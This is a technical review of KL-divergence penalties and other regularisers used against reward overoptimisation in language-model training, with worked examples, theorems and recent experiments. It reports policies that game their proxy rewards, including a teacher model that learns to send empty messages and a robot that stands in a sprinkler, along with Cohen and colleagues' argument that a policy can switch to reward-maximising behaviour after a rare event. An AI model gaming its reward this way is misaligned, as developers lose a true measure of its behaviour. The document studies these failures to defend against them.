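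For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to compare models trained with different fixed KL coefficients. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. At β = 0.02, a gain of one point in proxy reward offsets 50 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty would barely restrain the optimal policy.

Training usually stops well before that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimum in a test with a known reward, and found a significant gap after two million training samples, which longer training largely closed. The final divergence therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β. This helps to reconcile the InstructGPT ratings with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping, because an unpenalised policy moves further from the starting policy over a fixed number of steps. Lambert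 goes further, claiming that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation even at a given divergence, but requires more training steps.

### Charging each token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into a sum:

ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T,

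where δ_t is the logarithm of how much likelier token t has become, given the text before it. The training program can charge βδ_t for each token and add the proxy score at the end. A token that has become less likely earns a refund, but the average charge over the policy's outputs is never negative.

An early token also affects the KL penalty on later tokens, because it changes the text that follows. If an unusual opening word commits the model to 50 more tokens of unusual phrasing, each adding 0.1 nats of KL divergence, the correct update lowers the opening word's probability to account for all 5 nats. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that a common implementation of GRPO omits this effect on later tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method for tasks with checkable answers, samples several responses to a prompt and compares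 each reward with the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Its usual form adds a separate penalty for each token to the training loss, so the update to a token's probability accounts only for that token's own penalty.

Yao and colleagues add the later charges back, giving token i the weight

A − β (δ_i + δ_(i+1) + … + δ_T),

where A is the response's reward relative to its group. In their main test on mathematics with a large model, this raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, and the policy drifted less. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before GRPO compares the responses would not work as well, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would then distort both.

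The way the penalty is estimated can also cause problems. Many programs estimate it as u − ln u − 1, where u is the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. This estimate is never negative and its average equals the KL divergence, but its gradient is not that of the KL divergence. If a token has become 1,000 times less likely than under the reference policy and is still sampled, the update pushes its probability back up with a weight of 999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an openly available language model, found that such noisy updates accumulate and make training unstable. Its method multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the token to that of the policy that sampled it.

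Because the KL penalty is summed over tokens, it also penalises some changes much less than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the reward is agreement with the model's own most frequent answer. Changing only the final answer adds divergence at a few tokens, while changing the whole chain of reasoning adds it at hundreds. The penalty therefore favours a policy that always settles on the same answer and leaves its reasoning almost unchanged.

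### What the penalty costs and what it assumes

The earlier split of regret into three parts shows what the penalty can achieve. Its middle part, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂), was never positive when π̂ had the highest proxy score in the class. With a penalty, π̂ maximises Ĵ − β KL instead, so the best policy π* can have a higher proxy score, but only by a limited amount:

Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ β [KL(π*‖π₀) − KL(π̂‖π₀)].

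Regret is therefore at most the sum of the proxy's underestimate of the best policy, its overestimate of the chosen policy, and β times the difference between the two policies' divergences. In the medical example, the best policy always gives B and has a divergence of 2.31 nats, and the proxy does not underestimate this policy.

| β | Limit on the cost of restraint | Actual cost | Overestimate | Regret |
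|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.58 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.82 | −1.74 | 5.17 | 3.43 |

At β = 2 nearly all the regret comes from the KL constraint, and at β = 0.5 all of it comes from the proxy's error. The bound is loose because it leaves out how far π* is from π̂. Subtracting β KL(π*‖π̂) makes it exact.

By the same inequality, with the starting policy in place of π*, the penalised optimum's proxy score exceeds the starting policy's by at least β KL(π̂‖π₀). Training to this optimum can therefore lower the true reward only if the proxy's overestimate grows by more than β KL(π̂‖π₀).

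The penalty thus relies on the proxy being accurate on outputs the starting policy is likely to produce, and on its errors growing slowly as the policy moves away. Ziegler and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the range in which the reward model is valid. But KL divergence does not measure that range directly. In the gold-model experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a KL penalty gave steady gains only close to the starting policy, while a method that estimated which outputs were covered by the reward model's data avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes, for fallible automatic checkers, that the penalty depends only on the policy and its reference, not on which answers are correct, so it limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

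The penalty also relies on the starting policy being acceptable, because it discourages correcting a fault as much as introducing one. Suppose the starting policy recommends a dangerous dose in 5% of its answers. If the proxy scores these answers the same as the safe ones, the optimal policy still gives them 5% of the time. If the proxy scores them one point lower and β = 1, the optimal policy still gives them 1.9% of the time.

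Developers sometimes rely on the starting policy for qualities that the proxy leaves out. In Ziegler and colleagues' story-writing tasks, people judged only the style of a continuation, and the KL penalty was partly meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Step limits and entropy bonuses

Two other constraints resemble this penalty but protect against different problems. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes them by which policy they measure divergence from.

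The first limits how far the policy moves in one update. Proximal policy optimisation compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. Once an update has raised the probability of a rewarded token by a set fraction, often 20%, raising it further does not increase the objective. This slows the policy's movement away from the starting policy but doesn't limit the total distance, because the small steps add up. In the medical example, a response whose probability rose by 20% in every batch would go from 0.001 to more than one half in 35 batches.

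Some KL penalties keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of penalty with GRPO in experiments on models trained from scratch, which have no meaningful starting policy. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of an episode. The penalty kept the policy close to the data that the update relied on, but this does not show whether the reward was right.

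An entropy bonus rewards randomness, and is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, one that gives every response the same probability. Its optimum is proportional to e^(r̂/β) alone, so it ignores what the starting policy considered likely. At β = 1 in the medical example, an entropy bonus leads to C 94% of the time, while the penalty to the starting policy holds C below 5%. The penalty to the starting policy includes an entropy bonus, because

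−β KL(π‖π₀) = β × entropy of π + β × average of ln π₀.

The second term rewards text that the starting policy would probably have written, which protects against strange outputs with high proxy scores.

### Equal divergence, different optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning need very different divergences to reach the same gold score. The medical example shows one reason. Best-of-29 has a divergence of 2.02 nats from the starting policy and a true reward of 0.81. At the same divergence, the penalised optimum, with β just under 0.6, has a true reward of −1.2 and gives C 36% of the time, compared with 3% for best-of-29.

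Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it ranks C just above B whether the proxy scores C at 4 or at 400. The penalised optimum depends on how far C's score exceeds B's. It achieves the highest possible proxy score for its divergence, 1.69 compared with 1.04 for best-of-29, but in this example much of that score is error. Best-of-n is not always safer per nat of divergence. If the proxy scored C at 1.1, best-of-29 would be unchanged, while the penalised optimum at β = 0.2 would have a true reward of 0.87 at a divergence of 1.96 nats.

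Gao and colleagues also warn that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Raising C's probability tenfold, to 1%, and shrinking the others in proportion produces a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats, but lowers the true reward from 0.095 to 0.058. A budget's safety for one method, proxy or task is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe for another.

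### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Developers now rely on the penalty less than they did for InstructGPT. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of course slides covering work from 2026, describes the usual choice as a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes for checkable tasks, no KL term at all. The models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without one. When developers do use the penalty, the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, although Lambert notes that it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers kept the term but found that the best strength differs by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

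One reason to drop the KL penalty is that a checker is harder to fool than a learned reward model. Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the penalised optimum approaches the starting policy restricted to passing answers as β shrinks. If the starting policy passes with probability p, the restricted policy's KL divergence from it is ln(1/p) nats, or 2.3 nats for a pass rate of 10%. Passing answers keep their relative frequencies, so even a tiny β selects a sensible target if the checker is accurate. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that gives the same answer every time.

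Other reasons for removing the KL penalty concern the speed and stability of learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2025 papers that describe the penalty as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, and GLM-5's developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". In TMax, their training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

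In long tasks with many tool calls, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and parts of a run may come from an older version of the policy. Many recipes therefore also limit divergence from the policy that produced the data. DeepSeek-V3.2's training, for example, ignores responses with below-average rewards if the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty, because it learns from the policy's own outputs.

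Several experiments from 2026 nevertheless found that the penalty helps, or at least delays failure:

- *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a reasoning model at the stage where overoptimisation appears. Without a penalty, its accuracy on competition mathematics began to decline at once. With β = 1 the model was stable but could not improve.
- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used rewards that the model generated itself, for instance from its own certainty. A coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse of training but did not prevent it.
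- *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces with rewards that are only partly checkable. Without a penalty, scores on recorded steps had a correlation of 0.63 with success on live tasks, and with a penalty the correlation was significantly stronger.

The last result is the most relevant to the problem of proxies because it compares an easily obtained measure with the outcome developers want. The other two mostly concern training that becomes unstable or makes outputs less varied, which can happen even when the reward is correct.

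A very low KL coefficient leaves the policy free to change in ways the reward does not measure. *Euston* (2026) trained a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, with an exact check of the final answer and a coefficient of 0.001. The paper notes that such a low value gives the model substantial freedom to move away from the starting policy, and therefore treats a separate test of its general abilities as essential.

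A low coefficient also gives little protection if the checker is wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses checkers that make random mistakes. Without a penalty, training drives the share of correct answers towards 100% if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and towards zero if it accepts wrong ones more often. With any positive β, the share instead settles between these extremes, at a point that depends on β. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 60% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum still gives correct answers 27% of the time. At β = 0.001, the odds of a correct answer shrink by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so practically no answers are correct.

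## Where the KL constraint does not protect

In all the examples so far, a high enough KL coefficient would have limited the damage by keeping the true reward close to the starting policy's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes proxies whose score can rise without any gain in true reward, however high the coefficient.

### Rare, very large errors

As in the discussion of noise, X is the true reward of a response, Z the proxy's error on it, and P = X + Z the proxy score. The error has a heavy tail if, for every positive s,

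e^(st) Pr(Z > t) → ∞ as t → ∞.

An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise the tail is light. A standard normal variable has a light tail and exceeds 10 with a probability of about 10⁻²³. A variable that exceeds t with a probability of 1/t² for every t above 1 has a heavy tail, and it exceeds 10 with a probability of 1/100.

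Kwa and colleagues assume that the error has a heavy tail and the true reward does not, so the proxy score has a heavy tail too. A policy can then raise its proxy score by making only the most extreme scores more likely. Suppose it raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average score rises by at least about c, because each of these responses scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

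(c/t) × ln[1 / Pr(P > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. The gain does not shrink, and c can be as large as one likes.

With the 1/t² tail, errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹² and average two million. Raising their probability to 10⁻⁵ adds 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the average proxy score. The KL divergence is about 0.00015 nats, which is 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷) minus 10⁻⁵ for the slightly lower probability of all other errors. With a higher threshold, the gain can be larger and the divergence smaller.

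| Threshold | Chance of a larger error, before | After | Gain in proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 20 | 0.082 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 0.000027 |

The true reward hardly changes. If it is normally distributed, the earlier bound σ√(2K) allows a gain of at most 0.017 standard deviations at 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed true reward, the gain tends to zero as the divergence does. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimisation has achieved nothing, which is much milder than a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense. But if a few responses are so harmful that the true reward has a heavy lower tail, a policy with almost no divergence can also lose any amount of true reward.

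Raising the KL coefficient β does not help. At β = 1,000, the policy in the second row still gains 20 points of proxy score for a penalty of 0.15. The penalised objective has no maximum at any β, because the average of e^(P/β) under the starting policy is infinite.

The construction also works for a language model, because the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can make all texts that score above t more likely by the same factor, and the KL divergence between the text distributions then equals the KL divergence between the score distributions.

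Best-of-n is much less exposed to this problem, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely. The policy in the second row makes extreme errors ten million times as likely, and best-of-n would need at least ten million draws to do the same. The KL divergence does not reflect this difference because it is an average over the new policy's outputs, nearly all of which are ordinary.

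### How likely this outcome is

Ordinary policy-gradient training would probably never sample a response with a probability of 10⁻¹², and so could not reinforce it. The post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, which presents the same result, warned that it would be impossible for observers to distinguish a policy that exploits such responses from the starting policy, since the two almost always behave the same way. A reader replied that if training did sample these responses, their enormous scores would be easy to spot. Its authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They remain concerned about future training methods that optimise better and whose rewards people cannot inspect.

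Kwa and colleagues also note that policies with almost no divergence are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think training would more likely increase both the proxy score and the divergence without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the proxy score is very high, a policy gains more by giving up some quality to make its rare errors more extreme than by making those errors rarer. They therefore expect the true reward to end up near its starting value, though their argument is informal.

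Bounding the proxy removes this problem. If all scores lie between 0 and 10, a policy 0.00015 nats from the starting policy gains less than 0.1 points. But bounding does not prevent overoptimisation in general, which occurs in the medical example even though the proxy never exceeds 4. Bounding can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded by profit, which is known to have heavy tails. If developers clip the profits, the agent receives the same reward for any loss beyond the limit, so it has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

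### Light tails and independent errors

If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, a KL penalty works well. The penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by

e^(P/β) = e^(X/β) × e^(Z/β).

Because X and Z are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of true rewards, which changes exactly as it would if the proxy were perfect. If the true reward is normal with variance σ², its average rises by σ²/β. The error still accounts for part of the KL divergence. If the error is also normal with the same variance, it accounts for half, and the gain at a given divergence is 71% of the gain with a perfect proxy.

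Kwa and colleagues prove that, for errors with light tails, the average true reward grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided the true reward has no upper bound. Their definition of a light tail is slightly too broad for this theorem because it includes errors whose chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), for which the penalised objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less. The theorem requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

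They find the same contrast when selection keeps only responses with a proxy score above a threshold, again assuming that the error is independent of true reward. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the error has the 1/t² tail. A response with a true reward of 5 needs an error of 995 to pass, and one with a true reward of 0 needs an error of 1,000. The first is only about 1% more likely to pass, so selection barely favours the higher true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to its value before selection. If the error is instead standard normal and the threshold is 10, a response with a true reward of 5 is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as likely to pass as one with a true reward of 0. In this case, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

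Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and without it, light-tailed error is not enough to protect the true reward. Suppose true rewards are standard normal and the proxy equals the true reward, except that it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −2 and −1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and its tail is light. A moderate threshold on the proxy raises the average true reward. But most responses that score above 3 do so because of noise, and as the threshold rises further, the average true reward falls towards −1. This example is adapted from one in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where the noise affects true rewards between −1 and 1. The paper gives the limit in that case as 0, but it is 1, because responses at the top of the range need the least noise to pass the threshold.

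Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which optimisation drives the true reward towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. The dependence between the error and the true reward can therefore matter more than how heavy the error's tail is.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this kind of dependence for problems with checkable answers. Suppose a reward model's scores for right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and its scores for wrong answers are normal with a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. Right answers win when n is small because their mean is higher. Wrong answers win when n is large because the highest of n normal scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The two maxima are equal at about

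n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this gives about 260 draws. With more draws, accuracy eventually falls to zero. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives a general order of priority in which an extreme score is most likely to come from the group with the heaviest tail, then the largest spread, and only then the highest reward.

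Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n can therefore fail on real reward models without any heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that dependence explains the falls in true reward measured by Gao and colleagues, but do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

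### Measurements on real reward models

The error is as hard to observe as the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy score instead. If the score has a light tail, the error very probably does too, since a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled out by one in the true reward. They tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha.

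Scores from the Pythia model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats because Llama would almost never write that sequence.

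These results are reassuring about moderately rare responses. But a sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about events with a probability of one in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Later work mostly agrees. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition problem. The upper tail of the scores closely followed a normal curve, although the bulk was irregular. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and choose responses more cautiously where it is heavy. They first scale the scores to between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. Their estimates therefore do not test for the unbounded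 errors in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined toxicity-classifier scores for four language models, using an index that is positive for heavy tails and zero or below for light ones. The index was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models, but this was an artefact of the classifier reporting probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and looked further into the tail, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether their estimates were stable.

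Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the results with a KL penalty. The gold score, taken from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. The transformation preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not have affected best-of-n. It also turns a score of 3 into 6,561 at the eighth power, while the KL coefficient β stays at 1, so part of the collapse may come from a penalty that was too weak for the new scale.

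The collapse did not occur when Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which penalise large increases in probability much more heavily. For the policy in the second row of the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.00015 for KL.

Another experiment trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by sending it raw tokens without the prompt, a method known to produce nonsense with abnormally high scores. With a KL penalty, the Skywork score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. This shows that a modern reward model can give extreme scores to text unlike anything in ordinary use, but not how often the starting policy would write such text.

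### Staying close to an imitator

A KL constraint can fail even when the proxy's scores are bounded, if the starting policy is only a learned imitation of people the developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for language models, which are first trained to imitate human text. A policy close to the imitator may still do things those people would never do, though developers might hope otherwise.

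Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small. A small divergence in this direction means that the imitator rarely gives a low probability to what people do, but it can still give some probability to things people never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.001 nats. If a new policy takes the action 5% of the time, KL(new policy‖imitator) is only 0.15 nats, but KL(new policy‖people) is infinite.

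A good imitator needs to give some probability to such actions in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in the program describing it, then updates the weights on the data. Suppose two of these hypotheses differ only after an event E, which has never happened. Under the first, people always behave in some normal way. Under the second, they behave the same way until E happens, and then do whatever maximises a certain reward. The data cannot distinguish between the two, so the second keeps its prior weight relative to the first, which depends only on the lengths of their programs.

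If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that waits for E and then switches to maximising the reward is at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, from the imitator over its entire remaining life. The theorem states this in general. For any reward function and any unprecedented event, some policy comes as close as one likes to the maximum reward at a divergence of at most

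K(reward function) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program for each item. The target is a number that encodes how much reward the policy should reach, and d is the length of the code for the search itself.

The behaviour after the switch may be very complicated, but it has a short description: "search for the actions with the highest reward". The bound also does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data makes unprecedented events only slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

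The theorem does not show that the resulting behaviour is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on separate arguments that near-maximal reward is dangerous when the reward is imperfect. They call d small but give no figure for it. A tight budget for an agent's whole life might still exclude the switch, since 10 nats is only about 14 bits, which is very little code. But developers usually control divergence per response, and 10 nats per response add up to 10,000 over 1,000 responses.

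### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a policy trained from Mixtral played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a sentiment model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. Conversations ended after 256 tokens, and the training software enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

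When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Because empty turns use hardly any tokens, the conversation could contain many of them. The teacher's first few silences used much of the allowed divergence. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing transcripts, preferred untrained Mixtral's teaching to that of the 10-nat policies in 85% of cases and to that of the 20-nat policies in 89%.

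A policy 10 nats from Mixtral can behave in a way that Mixtral would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, though they did not measure this. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should watch total divergence rather than the average per token.

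The experiment confirms that an imitator can make a simple, unusual pattern likely enough that continuing it adds little to the KL penalty. It does not show that policies incur a small penalty because they maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. Like every real system, Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Cohen and colleagues reply that if even ideal reasoning has this flaw, better imitators should not be expected to remove it.

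### An imitator that asks for help

They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps all hypotheses that remain reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose that under one hypothesis a driver brakes 70% of the time and swerves otherwise, and under another the driver brakes 90% of the time and sounds the horn otherwise. The cautious imitator brakes with probability 0.7 and never swerves or sounds the horn. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

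If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the people, and it gives zero probability to any action they would never take. Developers can make the imitator as likely as they choose to keep the correct hypothesis, but raising that probability makes it keep more hypotheses and ask for help more often. The probability that it asks for help provably tends to zero over time.

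Nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. They also concede that keeping a system close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people.

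## Other ways to limit the damage from a wrong proxy

A policy can make a very rare response many times more likely while barely increasing its KL divergence from the starting policy, and most of the failures above depend on this. Several other restraints penalise such changes heavily. A few do not rely on distance from the starting policy.

### A penalty that grows with rarity

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. Chi-squared divergence averages the increase itself:

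χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) − 1].

In the medical example, the policies that always give B and always give C have KL divergences of 2.3 and 6.9 nats, so a KL penalty is three times as large for C as for B. Their chi-squared divergences are 9.1 and 999, so a chi-squared penalty is 110 times as large for C. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that made extreme errors ten million times as likely has a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

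Laidlaw and colleagues use this divergence to set a lower limit on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and σ̂ and σ their standard deviations. If ρ is positive, then every policy π that gives only responses the starting policy might also give satisfies

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/ρ) { [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)] / σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) }.

To prove the theorem, we shift and scale the true reward and the proxy so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting policy, and call the results z and ẑ. Then ẑ − ρz has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of ẑ − ρz under π is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

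The limit is quite tight for the KL-penalised policies in the medical example, where ρ is 0.70. At β = 2, the chi-squared divergence is 0.068, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.074 standard deviations of true reward. The actual gain is 0.092. At β = 1, the divergence is 2.08 and the limit is −0.17, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss, and the true reward falls by 0.16 standard deviations.

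Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the right-hand side, which amounts to maximising Ĵ(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²). A higher correlation ρ allows a weaker penalty. If the right-hand side ends above zero, the true reward has provably risen. However, for every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a task in which some policy improves both the proxy score and the true reward, but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

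The effect of the penalty is easier to calculate with χ² in place of its square root. For a single prompt, the policy that maximises Ĵ − (λ/2)χ² multiplies each response's starting probability by

1 + (r̂(x, y) − Ĵ(π₀)) / λ,

provided that this is not negative for any response. The probabilities grow in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty they grow exponentially with it. The gain in true reward is then the covariance of proxy and true reward under the starting policy, divided by λ. In this range any positively correlated proxy raises the true reward, and a weaker penalty raises it more. When λ is smaller, the policy drops the lowest-scoring responses completely, and the true reward can fall.

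| λ | A | B | C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.437 | 0.543 | 0.020 | 0.461 |
| 0.103 | 0 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.806 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.307 | −0.535 |
| Limit as λ shrinks to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |

In this example, the best KL coefficient achieves a true reward of just over 0.125, so the chi-squared penalty is far better. But overoptimisation still begins under the chi-squared penalty once λ falls below 0.103.

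### Small changes that add up over a long run

In tasks with many steps, the usual penalty can miss a gradual drift into states the base policy rarely visits, because it compares only the probabilities of actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead apply the divergence to occupancy measures, which also reflect how often a policy visits each state.

One of their test environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions looked almost the same, but over time the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

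In a simpler case, an agent in a good state moves to a permanently bad one with a probability of 1% per step under the base policy and 2% under the new policy. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 nats per step, but the average time in the good state halves, from 100 steps to 50. Laidlaw and colleagues use a task of this kind to show that penalties on actions can't guarantee an improvement. For any divergence in a very wide class and any scaling of the penalty, there is a task where some policy has a higher penalised score than the base policy but a lower true reward.

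The two kinds of penalty are identical for a language model that answers one prompt with one response. The difference matters for agents that use tools or talk with a user over many turns, because the environment also affects which states they reach.

A penalty on occupancy measures is harder to compute because nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy visits each state and action in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. They use its output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy does, and subtract a corresponding penalty from the proxy reward. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

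The five test environments included glucose control and the traffic simulation. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes on a small grid, and its proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth test trained a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one as the gold model. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, each with the best penalty coefficient.

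| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
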